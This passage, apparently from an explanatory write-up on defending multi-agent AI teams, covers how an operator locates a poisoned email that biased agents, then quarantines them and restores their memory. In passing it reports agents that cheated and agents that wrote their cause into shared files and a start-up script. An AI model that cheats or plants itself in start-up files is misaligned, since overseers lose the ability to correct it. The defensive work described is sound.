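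Real traces would be harder. If an agent had read 16 messages and one of them was responsible, the operator could find it in four rounds of replays by replacing half of the remaining candidates each time. This search wouldn't work if the effect had built up over several messages, as it might when agents keep repeating a number. The hourly test also has to detect the change. If the coder had shifted by only a few percentage points, the coder could have passed the 10:00 test, and the operator would have searched the wrong hour.

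### Quarantine and restoration

Once the operator has found the source, the record also shows what the source could have reached. In the example, the operator should withhold A, B and D and pause all four agents, including the planner, which passed every test but would send the number on again. Document C can stay because it is older than the email.

Isolating flagged agents can stop a team from finishing its task. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five specialised agents that answered questions together. The team produced a final answer, right or wrong, in 68% of cases when the system isolated flagged agents, and in 98% when it instead steered their activations back towards normal. Steering requires an open model, but an operator of closed models could replace a paused agent with a fresh copy in the same role.

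The operator then restores the agents' contexts and memory files from copies made before the email arrived, because a copy from just before the first failed test could already contain the number. Vaid's fresh agents mostly lost the habit of cheating, which gives some reason to hope that this will work. Restoring memory may not be enough if agents have saved material elsewhere. Some agents in the experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues wrote their cause into shared files and a start-up script, so a clean copy should cover the whole workspace.

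If the number that carries a bias belongs to a real invoice, the restored agents will need it again as soon as they return to work. To keep it from them, the operator could have ordinary software replace it with a random number in every document they read, then put the real number back when a payment goes out.
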